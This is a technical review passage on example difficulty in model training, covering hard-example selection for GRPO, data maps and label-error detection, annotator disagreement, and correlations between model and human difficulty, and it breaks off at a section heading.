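In reinforcement learning, difficult examples can be the most useful. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that question's answers, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

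If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is 99% for a success rate of p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.05 or 0.95, and zero for p = 0 or 1. The formula by itself favours questions of medium difficulty. Hard questions can still contribute more over a whole training run, because success rates rise. An easy question soon reaches p = 1 and stops contributing, while a hard one passes through the middle of the range.

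Pikus and colleagues estimated p before training by sampling five or ten answers to each question, then trained on the hardest 10% of questions, the easiest 10%, the middle 10% or a random 10%. The table shows the gains in percentage points on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Easiest 10% | Middle 10% | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
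| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest questions worked best for every model. Pikus and colleagues emphasise the large gap between hard and easy questions, but choosing the hardest questions instead of random ones gains only 1 to 5 points. Mixed groups also don't fully explain the results, and variety may matter as well. For the two Qwen models and Phi-4, the middle questions produced mixed groups slightly more often than the random ones did, but training on the random ones worked better.

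On a second task, tracking objects as they swap places, the Qwen models showed larger gains over random selection. But the task had only 125 training puzzles, so each 10% subset contained about 12. The out-of-distribution evidence is even weaker because it comes from only 15 competition problems. Qwen3-4B solved five of them before training, six after training on the hardest questions, and five after training on random ones.

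The results for DPO and GRPO are compatible because a difficult item has a different effect in each. DPO, like ordinary fine-tuning, pushes the model towards the recorded answer even if that answer is wrong or beyond the model's ability. In GRPO, a question that the model never gets right produces no update, so it wastes computing time but does little harm. How hard the hardest 10% of questions are also depends on the pool. If nearly all the questions in the pool were impossible for the model, the hardest 10% would teach it nothing. A method by Sun and colleagues, which Pikus and colleagues contrast with their own, guards against this by re-estimating difficulty during training and favouring moderately hard questions.

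### What separates the successes from the failures

The model's ability at the task is the best-supported factor in whether the gain holds. Maps from weak models failed in the experiments of Du and colleagues, and in both question-answering failures the model was either very small or performed close to chance on new questions. But ability isn't sufficient, because RoBERTa-large could do the SST-5 task and training on the ambiguous third still failed.

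The type of test may matter too. The clearest gains on new data are on tests designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts, such as Adversarial SQuAD. Yelp reviews differ from film reviews, but they weren't written to mislead models. If ambiguous examples help mainly by weakening shortcuts, they should help most on tests where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This fits the 2020 results and the SST-5 failure, but not Mandal's adversarial tests, unless the small model explains those results.

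Whether to favour high-variability or high-confidence examples probably depends on label quality. When many labels are wrong or debatable, as in some of the synthetic data, selecting difficult examples also selects errors. Small subsets are also risky, mainly because training can collapse on a few thousand difficult examples.

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so they are hypotheses. The evidence does not justify assuming that the ambiguous third will help on a new task, so a team that wants to use it should run its own comparison.

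### Checks for a selection experiment

1. **Compare with a random subset of the same size.** Draw several random subsets, because one can be unusually good or bad. If items differ in length, match the number of words too, and give every subset the same number of training updates. Include the full dataset as a second baseline.

2. **Use several seeds.** If single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. With five runs of each method it is 0.6. Some of the repeats should include a new map, since the selected items also change between runs. Report every score, and look for runs at chance level, which have probably collapsed.

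3. **Use a large, independent test set.** When two models answer the same n questions and exactly one of them is right on a share d, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d / n). If d is 10%, detecting a gain of two points at two standard errors takes about 1,000 questions. With 59 questions, the standard error alone is about four points. The test set should play no part in choosing the selection rule, the subset size or the stopping point.

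4. **Check the model that makes the map.** Its accuracy on held-out items should be well above chance and should improve during training. If only its training accuracy improves, the map mostly shows memorisation.

5. **Try a mixture with easy items.** Swapping in about a tenth of easy-to-learn items, as in the WinoGrande experiment, may rescue a subset on which training fails. Adding copies of the ambiguous items to the full dataset avoids discarding anything but takes more computing time.

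## Separating mislabelled examples from hard ones

Low confidence on an item has at least five possible causes:

- The gold label is wrong. One WinoGrande item describes Amy's handwriting as meticulous and Cynthia's as often sloppy, and asks which of them was careless. The gold label is Amy.
- The item is valid but rare, like a photograph of an airplane on grass in a dataset where most airplanes are in the sky.
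- The item doesn't belong to the task, like a picture of a dog in a set of handwritten digits.
- More than one answer is defensible. In another WinoGrande item, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, and the question is who has to be at work at 10 am. The gold label is Aaron, but Samuel is about as plausible.
- The model lacks the skill, as RoBERTa-large did with medical exam questions.

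Deleting every low-confidence item would remove useful ones too. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the lowest-confidence third of QNLI, it scored 1.6 points higher on Adversarial SQuAD than a model trained on the full dataset.

### The 2020 noise test

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence indicates a wrong label by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items, or about 400, and retraining RoBERTa-large on the altered data. They chose these items from the easy-to-learn region, where existing errors were least likely. After retraining, the flipped items had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability.

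The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to separate flipped items from unflipped ones using confidence alone, which amounts to choosing a cut-off. They trained and tested it on equal numbers of each, and it made no mistakes on the test items. A classifier that used only variability did much worse, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 70%.

The classifier flagged 31 of the roughly 40,000 items in the original WinoGrande data. A similar experiment on SNLI flagged about 15,000 of roughly 550,000 items. Two of the researchers then re-annotated a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output. They could mark an item as too ambiguous to label, and discussed their disagreements afterwards.

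The table shows what they found and what would happen if someone deleted every flagged item. The counts are estimates from the sample percentages.

| | WinoGrande | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | 31 | 15,000 |
| Mislabelled or ambiguous, among flagged items | 67% | 76% |
| Valid items lost by deleting all flagged items | 10 | 3,600 |
| Mislabelled or ambiguous, among unflagged items | 13% | 4% |
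| Mislabelled or ambiguous items left in the data | 5,200 | 21,400 |

The classifier has fairly good precision (the share of flagged items that really have a problem), but it misses most of the problems. It finds about 21 of 5,200 mislabelled or ambiguous items in WinoGrande, or 0.4%, and about 35% in SNLI. Unsurprisingly, given how few it finds, retraining the model without the flagged WinoGrande items made little difference.

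The samples were small. The paper describes 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items per dataset, which can't be right for WinoGrande, where the classifier flagged only 31. In SNLI, the 4% problem rate among unflagged pairs comes from two items out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. That would leave between 5,000 and 75,000 problem items in the data.

The precision for wrong labels alone is also lower than the percentages in the table, which include ambiguous items. Losing 3,600 valid pairs from SNLI could do harm, because they are the valid pairs with the lowest confidence, and rare and difficult cases are probably overrepresented among them.

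### Why perfect detection did not carry over

The planted errors were unusually easy to find. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an easy two-option item a probability of 0.97. If a researcher flips the label, the new gold label gets only 0.03. Annotators are more likely to make mistakes on confusing items, where the model might give the right answer only 0.60. The wrong label then gets 0.40, which is also common for correctly labelled items.

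Testing on equal numbers of flipped and unflipped items also makes a classifier look better than it is. If it finds every error and wrongly flags 1% of correctly labelled items, its precision is 99% on the balanced test but 50% on a dataset where 1% of the labels are wrong.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, created more realistic errors by replacing correct labels with wrong ones that annotators had given. On tweets labelled with parts of speech, random errors had distinctly high losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels.

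Accuracy on clean test data also fell steadily as the share of human errors grew, but stayed high with random errors. Human errors tend to follow patterns in the text, which a model can learn. It then gives the wrong labels a high probability, so they won't be in the low-confidence part of a data map.

### Benchmarks of error detection

Errors are only one of the things a difficulty score can pick up. In their 2024 benchmark, Seedat and colleagues planted eight kinds of hardness, mainly in MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have very few wrong labels of their own. They then measured how well 13 scores ranked the planted items above the rest, in over 14,000 combinations of score, kind of hardness, dataset, network, share of hard items and random seed. The planted items belonged to three groups:

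- **Mislabelled items** had a random wrong label, a label that was a likely mistake for their class, or one that was a likely mistake for the particular picture, such as "truck" for a car.
- **Outliers** were pictures with added noise or a changed texture, or pictures from an unrelated dataset.
- **Atypical items** were pictures shifted so that part was cut off, or magnified to twice their size.

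Scores based on probabilities or logits, including data maps and AUM, did best overall. Random wrong labels and unrelated pictures were much easier to detect than plausible wrong labels and atypical pictures. Detection generally became less reliable as the share of hard items rose.

The main experiments introduced one kind of hardness at a time, but real datasets can contain several at once. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that neither the scores nor their benchmark can identify which kinds a dataset contains.

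In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) looked only at wrong labels, both artificially added and real, in image and tabular data. Every method had to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels. No method was best in every setting, but the most reliable one resembles cartography. It averages each label's probability over all epochs, then compares the gold label's average with the highest average among the other labels.

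With two labels, this method ranks items the same way confidence does. With three, it can separate items that have the same confidence. Suppose the gold label's average probability is 0.40 for two items. The other two labels average 0.58 and 0.02 for the first item, and 0.30 each for the second. The first item is more suspicious because the model consistently favours one alternative.

The number of examples a method removes can matter as much as how it ranks them. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, mostly with random wrong labels. Their detector found 98% of the corrupted pictures, but only a third of the pictures it removed were corrupted. It deleted about 4,900 good pictures to remove about 2,500 bad ones. When 40% of the data was corrupted, 97% of the pictures the same detector removed were corrupted.

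Another version of the detector had a precision of only 14% at 5% corruption, but it also removed far more pictures. When Chen and colleagues made both versions remove the same number, the two versions had almost identical precision. Comparisons between detectors should therefore fix the number of removed items.

At 5% corruption, about half of the wrongly removed pictures were among the hardest 20% of their class. The share was 18% when only the hardest 10% counted as hard and 81% when the hardest 30% did, so the claim that detectors mostly confuse errors with hard examples depends heavily on the definition of "hard".

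### What a model forgets when training continues

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use a second round of training to separate errors from other hard items:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a model on A until it classifies every item in A correctly, including the mislabelled ones.
3. Continue training the same model on B only.
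4. For each item in A, record the epoch after which the model never classifies it correctly again.

A model trained on A and then on B quickly forgets the mislabelled examples in A. For example, a bird in A may be labelled "dog", but B contains many similar birds labelled "bird", so training on B soon changes the model's prediction. The model forgets rare examples slowly, because B has few or no similar examples to push the prediction away from the gold label. It mostly doesn't forget examples from a more complex but well-represented group, because B has many similar examples with the same labels.

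The table shows how well different scores found random wrong labels, which made up 10% of each dataset. Each value is the chance that a mislabelled item ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column also uses learning time, the epoch from which the model always classifies an item correctly during training on A.

| Dataset | Confidence | Forgetting time | Forgetting and learning time |
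|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Maini and colleagues report that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset, but confidence did slightly better on CIFAR-10. Combining forgetting time with learning time is more convincing. Among items that the model learns late, those it forgets early are probably mislabelled, while those it forgets slowly are more likely to be rare.

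Some valid items break this rule. When the researchers trained a model to tell horses from airplanes, the pictures it forgot earliest included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. These pictures are counterexamples to the shortcut of judging by background colour. B contains many pictures of airplanes on blue backgrounds, so training on it pushes the model towards the wrong answer for a horse against the sky. Deleting the items forgotten earliest could therefore remove some of the examples that best discourage shortcuts.

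The method is also sensitive to the learning rate in the second round, since the model forgets nothing if the rate is too low and may forget everything if the rate is too high. Scoring the whole dataset requires a second run with the halves swapped.

How an item's gold-label probability changes during the original training run is also a clue, and one that takes less compute to obtain. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds that predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the given label throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images are mixed. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) finds that hard valid items start with losses as high as those of mislabelled ones, but their losses then fall steadily. An item whose gold-label probability rises from 0.05 to 0.99 is therefore more likely to be valid than one that stays at 0.05.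 This clue weakens in long runs, because the model eventually memorises wrong labels too.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

These tests all assume that each item has one right label, but annotators can have good reasons to choose different ones. Researchers call this human label variation. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate it from mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

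In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece, and the hypothesis is that it can be as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and they stood by that label. One chose entailment and another chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations.

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. The next table shows how well different methods ranked errors ahead of valid labels. Average precision is 100 if all the errors come first.

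| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Data-map confidence | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, with the explanations | 31.3 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 40.8 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by confidence | 50.4 |

Confidence alone was only slightly better than chance, but combining it with the annotator counts gave the best result in the study. The test put data maps at a disadvantage because the map came from a small model trained on only these 500 pairs. A map from a stronger model trained on more data would probably do better.

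Language models can take over some of this work. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had models write explanations for each possible label and then score those explanations. Only one of 12 combinations of model and prompt ranked the errors better than the data map did. Removing the labels the models rejected improved a fine-tuned classifier's F1 score in all 24 comparisons. In 23 of them, however, it also moved the classifier's predictions further from the distribution of labels from 100 crowd workers, so the filtering probably removed some legitimate variation along with the errors. The models were from 2024, and current ones may do better.

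*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used several language models to relabel samples from four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Two experts then re-annotated the items on which the models disagreed with the original label, and found label errors in 6% to 21% of each sample. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disagreements were errors in the original labels. The experts sided with the models in about 62% of disagreements in one dataset but only 28% in another, so the method's precision on one dataset is a poor guide to its precision on another.

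A model's disagreement with a label is weaker evidence of an error when people also disagree about the label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that most disagreement between language models and people occurs on texts that also divide people. Such texts can be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Before correcting labels, a team should establish whether the task behaves as if it has one shared truth, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical check for this.

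### A review procedure

1. **Rank the items.** Sort them by confidence or AUM, averaged over at least three runs. If several people labelled each item, sort by the number who chose the gold label and use confidence to break ties.

2. **Review a sample first.** Take about 200 items from the bottom of the ranking and 400 at random from the rest. The low-ranked sample shows whether a full review is worthwhile. For SNLI's 15,000 flagged pairs, two annotators at 30 seconds per pair would need 250 hours in total. The random sample shows how many errors the ranking misses. If 4% of 400 items are wrong, the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%.

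3. **Re-annotate blind.** Mix the two samples and hide the original labels and the model's predictions. At least two people should label each item independently and give a short reason. They should be able to choose several labels or mark an item as invalid, and should discuss disagreements only afterwards. The choice of annotators matters a lot. When Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier check of 1,310 suspicious film reviews with stricter controls on crowd workers, the number without a majority label fell from 552 to 358. Only 183 had a wrong label that a majority agreed how to correct.

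4. **Correct, keep or drop each item.** Low confidence should decide which items people review, and their findings should decide what happens next:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers agree on a different label | Correct the label |
| Reviewers agree with the gold label | Keep the item, and collect more like it if it is rare |
| Reviewers have sound reasons for different labels | Keep all the defensible labels, or leave the item out of tests that allow only one |
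| The item is unanswerable or outside the task | Drop it |
| Reviewers lack the expertise to decide | Keep it for now and ask a specialist |

5. **Measure the effect.** Retrain on the cleaned data and compare the result with training on the original data, using a test set with carefully checked labels. Include a control that makes the same number of changes to random items. Nahum and colleagues did this when they corrected training labels automatically. Changing or removing labels that the language models confidently rejected improved the trained model, while doing the same to random items did not. Changing the label worked better than removing the item when the models were very confident.

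## Comparing model difficulty with human difficulty labels

Once reviewers have removed the labelling mistakes, the items that remain hard for a model may or may not be hard for people. Studies usually measure the match with a correlation between a human measure and a model score. Published values range from −0.28 to 0.56, partly because "human difficulty" can mean three different things:

- **Rubric labels.** Someone rates the question or counts one of its features, and nobody has to take a test. Common labels are school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. Another is the cognitive skill a question requires, usually on Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering (1) through understanding, applying and analysing to evaluating (5).
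- **Error rates.** These give the share of test-takers who got the item wrong.
- **Annotator disagreement.** This measures how often people who labelled the same item chose different labels. It doesn't require an answer key.

These measures can give different results for the same item. If 90 out of 100 people choose the same wrong answer, the error rate is 90% but there is little disagreement. An error rate also applies only to the group that took the test. An anatomy question might have an error rate of 10% among medical students and 80% among everyone else, although its rubric label is the same for both groups.

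### Rank correlation and what lowers it

Difficulty scores have different units, so most studies compare ranks. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the items' ranks on the two measures. It is 1 if both measures put the items in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When no items tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

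where dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks. Suppose people's error rates put five questions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model's error rates give the same questions ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Confidence and MDL scores are high for easy items, so a researcher has to reverse them before comparing them with error rates.

Small samples make ρ imprecise. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 items and 0.03 for 1,000.

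Random noise in either measure pushes the correlation towards zero. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items, and approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

On WinoGrande, the reliability of confidence is about 0.75, estimated from the correlation between seeds. If the human measure has a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.60 between the two will appear as 0.40. To estimate the reliability of human error rates, a researcher can split the test-takers into two random groups, correlate the groups' error rates, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2.

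Coarse scales create ties, which also limit the correlation. In a large dataset, if only one of the two measures has ties, the highest possible value is

maximum ρ = √(1 − (f₁³ + f₂³ + …))

where each f is the share of items at one level. Three equally common levels allow a correlation of up to 0.94, so a balanced scale does little harm. The limit is 0.82 for the 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions that Hase and colleagues took from MMLU, a set of exam questions. With two levels and only 10% of the items in one of them, it drops to 0.52.

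A narrow range of difficulty has a similar effect, because noise easily swamps small real differences. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the fraction of the normal spread that a dataset covers, the expected correlation is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

When difficulty scores have half their normal spread, a correlation of 0.60 between model and human difficulty falls to about 0.35. The spread is also narrow when nearly every model can answer nearly every question, even if people find some questions much harder than others.

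### Rubric labels

Hase and colleagues measured question difficulty with six human measures and the MDL score on four datasets of science, general knowledge and maths questions, though no dataset had all seven. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so the choice of measure largely determines which questions count as hard. Llama-2-70B was still less accurate on harder questions by every measure except answer length in MMLU. Every StrategyQA answer is "yes" or "no", so answer length would only separate the two answers there.

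Difficulty labels can correlate only weakly with a model's correctness even when the model is clearly less accurate on hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones correctly. The correlation between the label and whether the model answers correctly is only about 0.14. Averages over hundreds of questions reveal the difference, but the label is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular question right. A rubric label can therefore be good enough for building a harder test set and still be nearly useless for picking out individual hard items.

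Kordi and colleagues compared rubric labels with IRT difficulties estimated from thousands of models' answers. The table shows their two highest correlations and some of the lowest.

| Dataset | Rubric label | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
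| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Answer length | −0.28 |

On ARC, the school science questions, all the labels had weak positive correlations with IRT difficulty, including grade, expert rating and Bloom level.

The value on MMLU-Pro may be negative because answer length measures different things in different datasets. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so a short answer may be a number that the solver has to calculate, while a long one may be a definition that the solver only has to recognise. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the model scores come from over 4,000 models, character counts are exact, and with 12,032 questions the standard error is below 0.01.

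Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. Their results support the narrower claim that rubric labels predict model failures poorly. They had no error rates from people, and the labels might predict those just as poorly.

The number of reasoning steps was also a poor predictor of model difficulty on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) labelled questions easy if they needed one step, medium if they needed a calculation or several clauses, and hard if they involved several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell from easy to medium and again from medium to hard for only three of twelve models. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, all six orderings of the three accuracies would be equally likely, and two of the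 twelve models would show this pattern on average.

The benchmark may also be too small and too easy to show a modest effect. It has only 64 hard questions, so a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about 5 points. All twelve models got the same 143 questions right and the same five wrong, so only the other 258 questions can show differences between models.

### Agreement among annotators

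In SNLI, a model-based score and a human measure agree much better. Swayamdipta and colleagues used the development set, where five people had labelled each pair. They checked whether each annotator's label matched the majority label of the other four, breaking ties at random, and averaged the results. A unanimous pair scores 1 and a four-to-one split scores 0.8. A three-to-two split scores 0.3 on average, because the two in the minority never match and the other three, each compared with a tied vote, match half the time.

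The researchers then divided the data map into cells and calculated the mean human agreement in each. Agreement was high in cells with high model confidence, but people often disagreed about examples in low-confidence cells. Among cells with similar confidence, variability was of little further help in predicting agreement. The "ambiguous" region of a map is therefore not necessarily where people disagree most.

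This result is hard to compare with the correlations for rubric labels, because averaging over a cell hides the differences between its items. Confidence and agreement also both depend on the annotators' labels, so the disagreement that lowers the agreement score also makes the gold label harder to learn. Suppose three annotators choose neutral and two choose contradiction. The model trains on neutral, but many similar training pairs are probably labeled contradiction, so the probability it assigns to neutral stays low.

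SNLI's development set leaves out pairs without a majority label, which are the most disputed cases. The model also trained only on majority labels, so it could not learn directly how the annotators' votes were split.

Annotator agreement in SNLI mostly shows how clear the right label is. It depends little on knowledge or skill, since the sentences describe everyday scenes, such as a woman in a blue apron. The link between agreement and model confidence is therefore good evidence that models have difficulty with unclear labels, but not that they have difficulty with questions that need expertise.

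### Error rates from people who took the test

Error rates are a more direct measure of human difficulty, and several recent studies use them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams with difficulty data from real students. They fitted one-parameter IRT to the models' answers and correlated the resulting difficulty estimates with the students' results.

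*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, a study of the New York Times Spelling Bee, has the most precise human data. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of which must appear in every word. The study covers 58 puzzles, with results from 10,000 players for each. Some players may have used the game's optional hints, which could have raised the success rates.

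Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on obfuscated code, which does the same thing as the original but is deliberately hard to read. The tasks came from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of 20 short functions, each in five versions. Some versions had meaningless or misleading variable names, and others had a scrambled order of execution.

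| Test | People per item | Correlation between human and model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | Over 300 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | – | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | – | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | – | 0.39 |
| Spelling Bee | 10,000 | 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model |
| Obfuscated code, reasoning models | About 6 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Obfuscated code, other models | About 6 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

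All these correlations are positive except in the last row, but most are below 0.4. In the Spelling Bee, human difficulty accounts for 8% to 18% of the variance in the models' ranks.

The medical exam has the lowest correlation of the four exams, and it was very easy for the models. On 76% of its questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, and the same was true of 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest. By the formula for ties, a block of tied items that large would still allow a correlation of about 0.75, so ties don't fully explain the low figure. But on most questions, the ranking depends on whether one or two of the 21 models answered wrong, which is mostly noise. Repeating the analysis with weaker models would help to show whether the medical questions that are hard for students differ from those that are hard for models.

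In these exams, models often solved questions that students found hard, but the reverse was rare. Of the third of questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3% in any exam were answered correctly by fewer than half the models.

The Spelling Bee has clear mismatches in the other direction, such as "data" and "papa", which most people found and nearly all the model configurations missed. The player data have almost no noise, but each configuration attempted each puzzle only once, which is too few attempts to measure how often it would find a given word. The true correlations are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

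Noise is a bigger problem in the code study. Its published percentages are consistent with a total of 600 student answers, or about six per version of each function. With six answers, a success rate can have a standard error of 20 percentage points. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 are fairly high for a human measure this noisy.

The most accurate model in the code study, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, got 52% to 64% of answers right, depending on the version, and its results had a correlation of 0.37 with the students'. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, 0.47, but was right only 3% to 6% of the time, so its correlation depends on a small number of successes. Many of its failures may have had little to do with the code. On the original functions, its accuracy rose from 0% to 65% when the prompt included a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

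Expert and beginner programmers may also differ in which versions of a program they find hard. Misleading variable names lowered beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26%, while experts' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%. No model reproduced the experts' improvement. The 56% probably represents 15 correct answers out of 27, so the improvement could be due to chance.

*The Shared Word* groups its Dutch puzzles by how many of three human answers were correct. The table shows the accuracy of two models on each group.

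| Correct human answers | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 95.3% |

Some of the 43 puzzles that nobody solved are probably of ordinary difficulty. Human answers were correct 54% of the time overall, so if every puzzle had been equally hard, three people would still all have missed about 19 of the 200 by chance. Solving 72.5% of the 43 therefore doesn't mean solving 72.5% of puzzles that are beyond people.

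### Guesses about how hard people find an item

A model's failures are different from its predictions about what people find difficult. A maths teacher can do long division easily and still know that many pupils will get it wrong.

Li and colleagues compared students' results with both the models' estimates of difficulty and the models' own failures. To get the estimates, they showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked it to estimate the difficulty. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results across models and exams, the same as the average for the failures. GPT-4.1 made the best estimates, with an average correlation of 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34.

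The researchers conclude that failures match student difficulty even less well than guesses do, but this is true only of the better guessers, not of the average model. Combining the guesses of the best 14 models raised the correlation on SAT maths to 0.66, compared with 0.39 for failures. However, choosing the best 14 requires already having the students' results.

The guesses also had little connection with the models' own mistakes. When Li and colleagues compared a question that a model had got wrong with one it had got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. They interpret this as a lack of introspection. The test is not ideal for showing that, because the models had seen the correct answers and were asked about difficulty for students. But it does show that a guess can't replace a measurement of what is hard for the model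 itself.

Prompting models to answer like weak students doesn't solve the problem either, since it usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models sort questions from a reading and writing test into easy, medium and hard. They scored the results with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model they had trained on questions with known difficulty levels, scored 0.625. The test set had only 217 questions, so the gap could be due to chance, but ConvBERT was at least competitive with GPT-4.1.

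All the large language models struggled to identify hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Better performance on a test therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement about who will struggle with it. A study that uses a language model's ratings as human difficulty labels should check a sample against people's actual error rates.

### Why models and people find different items hard

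Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers score answers. Pall scored the same answers twice, once by matching text and once with a language model as judge. On the tasks both methods covered, text matching marked 99 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers wrong, and the judge accepted 93 of them. The judge makes mistakes too, but many of the 99 were probably correct answers in an unexpected format. Pall used the comparison to rank models, so it is unclear how much the scoring method changes which questions look hard.

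Reasoning is another cause with direct evidence. On the 43 Dutch puzzles that nobody solved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.5% without reasoning and 72.5% with maximum reasoning. Generating and checking many candidate words probably explains part of the gain. People seem to give up sooner, since 47 of the 79 answers initially marked wrong for one full-test participant were blank.

The code study's evidence about reasoning is weaker. The reasoning models matched the students' difficulty pattern and the other models did not, but the two groups also differ in size, developer and training data. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without it.

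Familiar answers seem to be easier for both people and models. In the Dutch puzzles, the answer's frequency in newspapers correlated with both model accuracy (0.45) and human success (0.34). A model is usually trained on far more text than any person has read, so a fact that few people know may still be well covered in its training data. This could explain why the medical exam was so easy for models, but the researchers did not test this by varying the training data.

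The puzzles also came from Dutch Wikipedia, which many models have probably trained on. A simple search program with access to the Wikipedia entries solved 69% of them, so memorizing those entries could help a model a lot.

Tokenization is an obvious possible cause of difficulty in spelling tasks, because models process text as tokens that often contain several letters. The Spelling Bee study tested whether longer words are harder because they contain more tokens. Among the Qwen models, which all split words in the same way, the number of tokens had no predictive value after accounting for the number of letters. Token count therefore doesn't explain the effect of length within that family, and the result leaves unexplained why models missed short words such as "data".

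The study offers two other explanations, both untested. Models may favour common letter patterns and overlook valid words that look unusual, such as those with double letters. They may also follow the rules less reliably as words get longer. Human success was only 1.3 times lower for words of seven or more letters than for four-letter words, whereas model success was between 1.5 and 71 times lower. Researchers could test the second explanation directly by adding rules while keeping the vocabulary the same. If the second explanation is right, models should miss more words.

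## Running an easy-to-hard experiment with human difficulty labels

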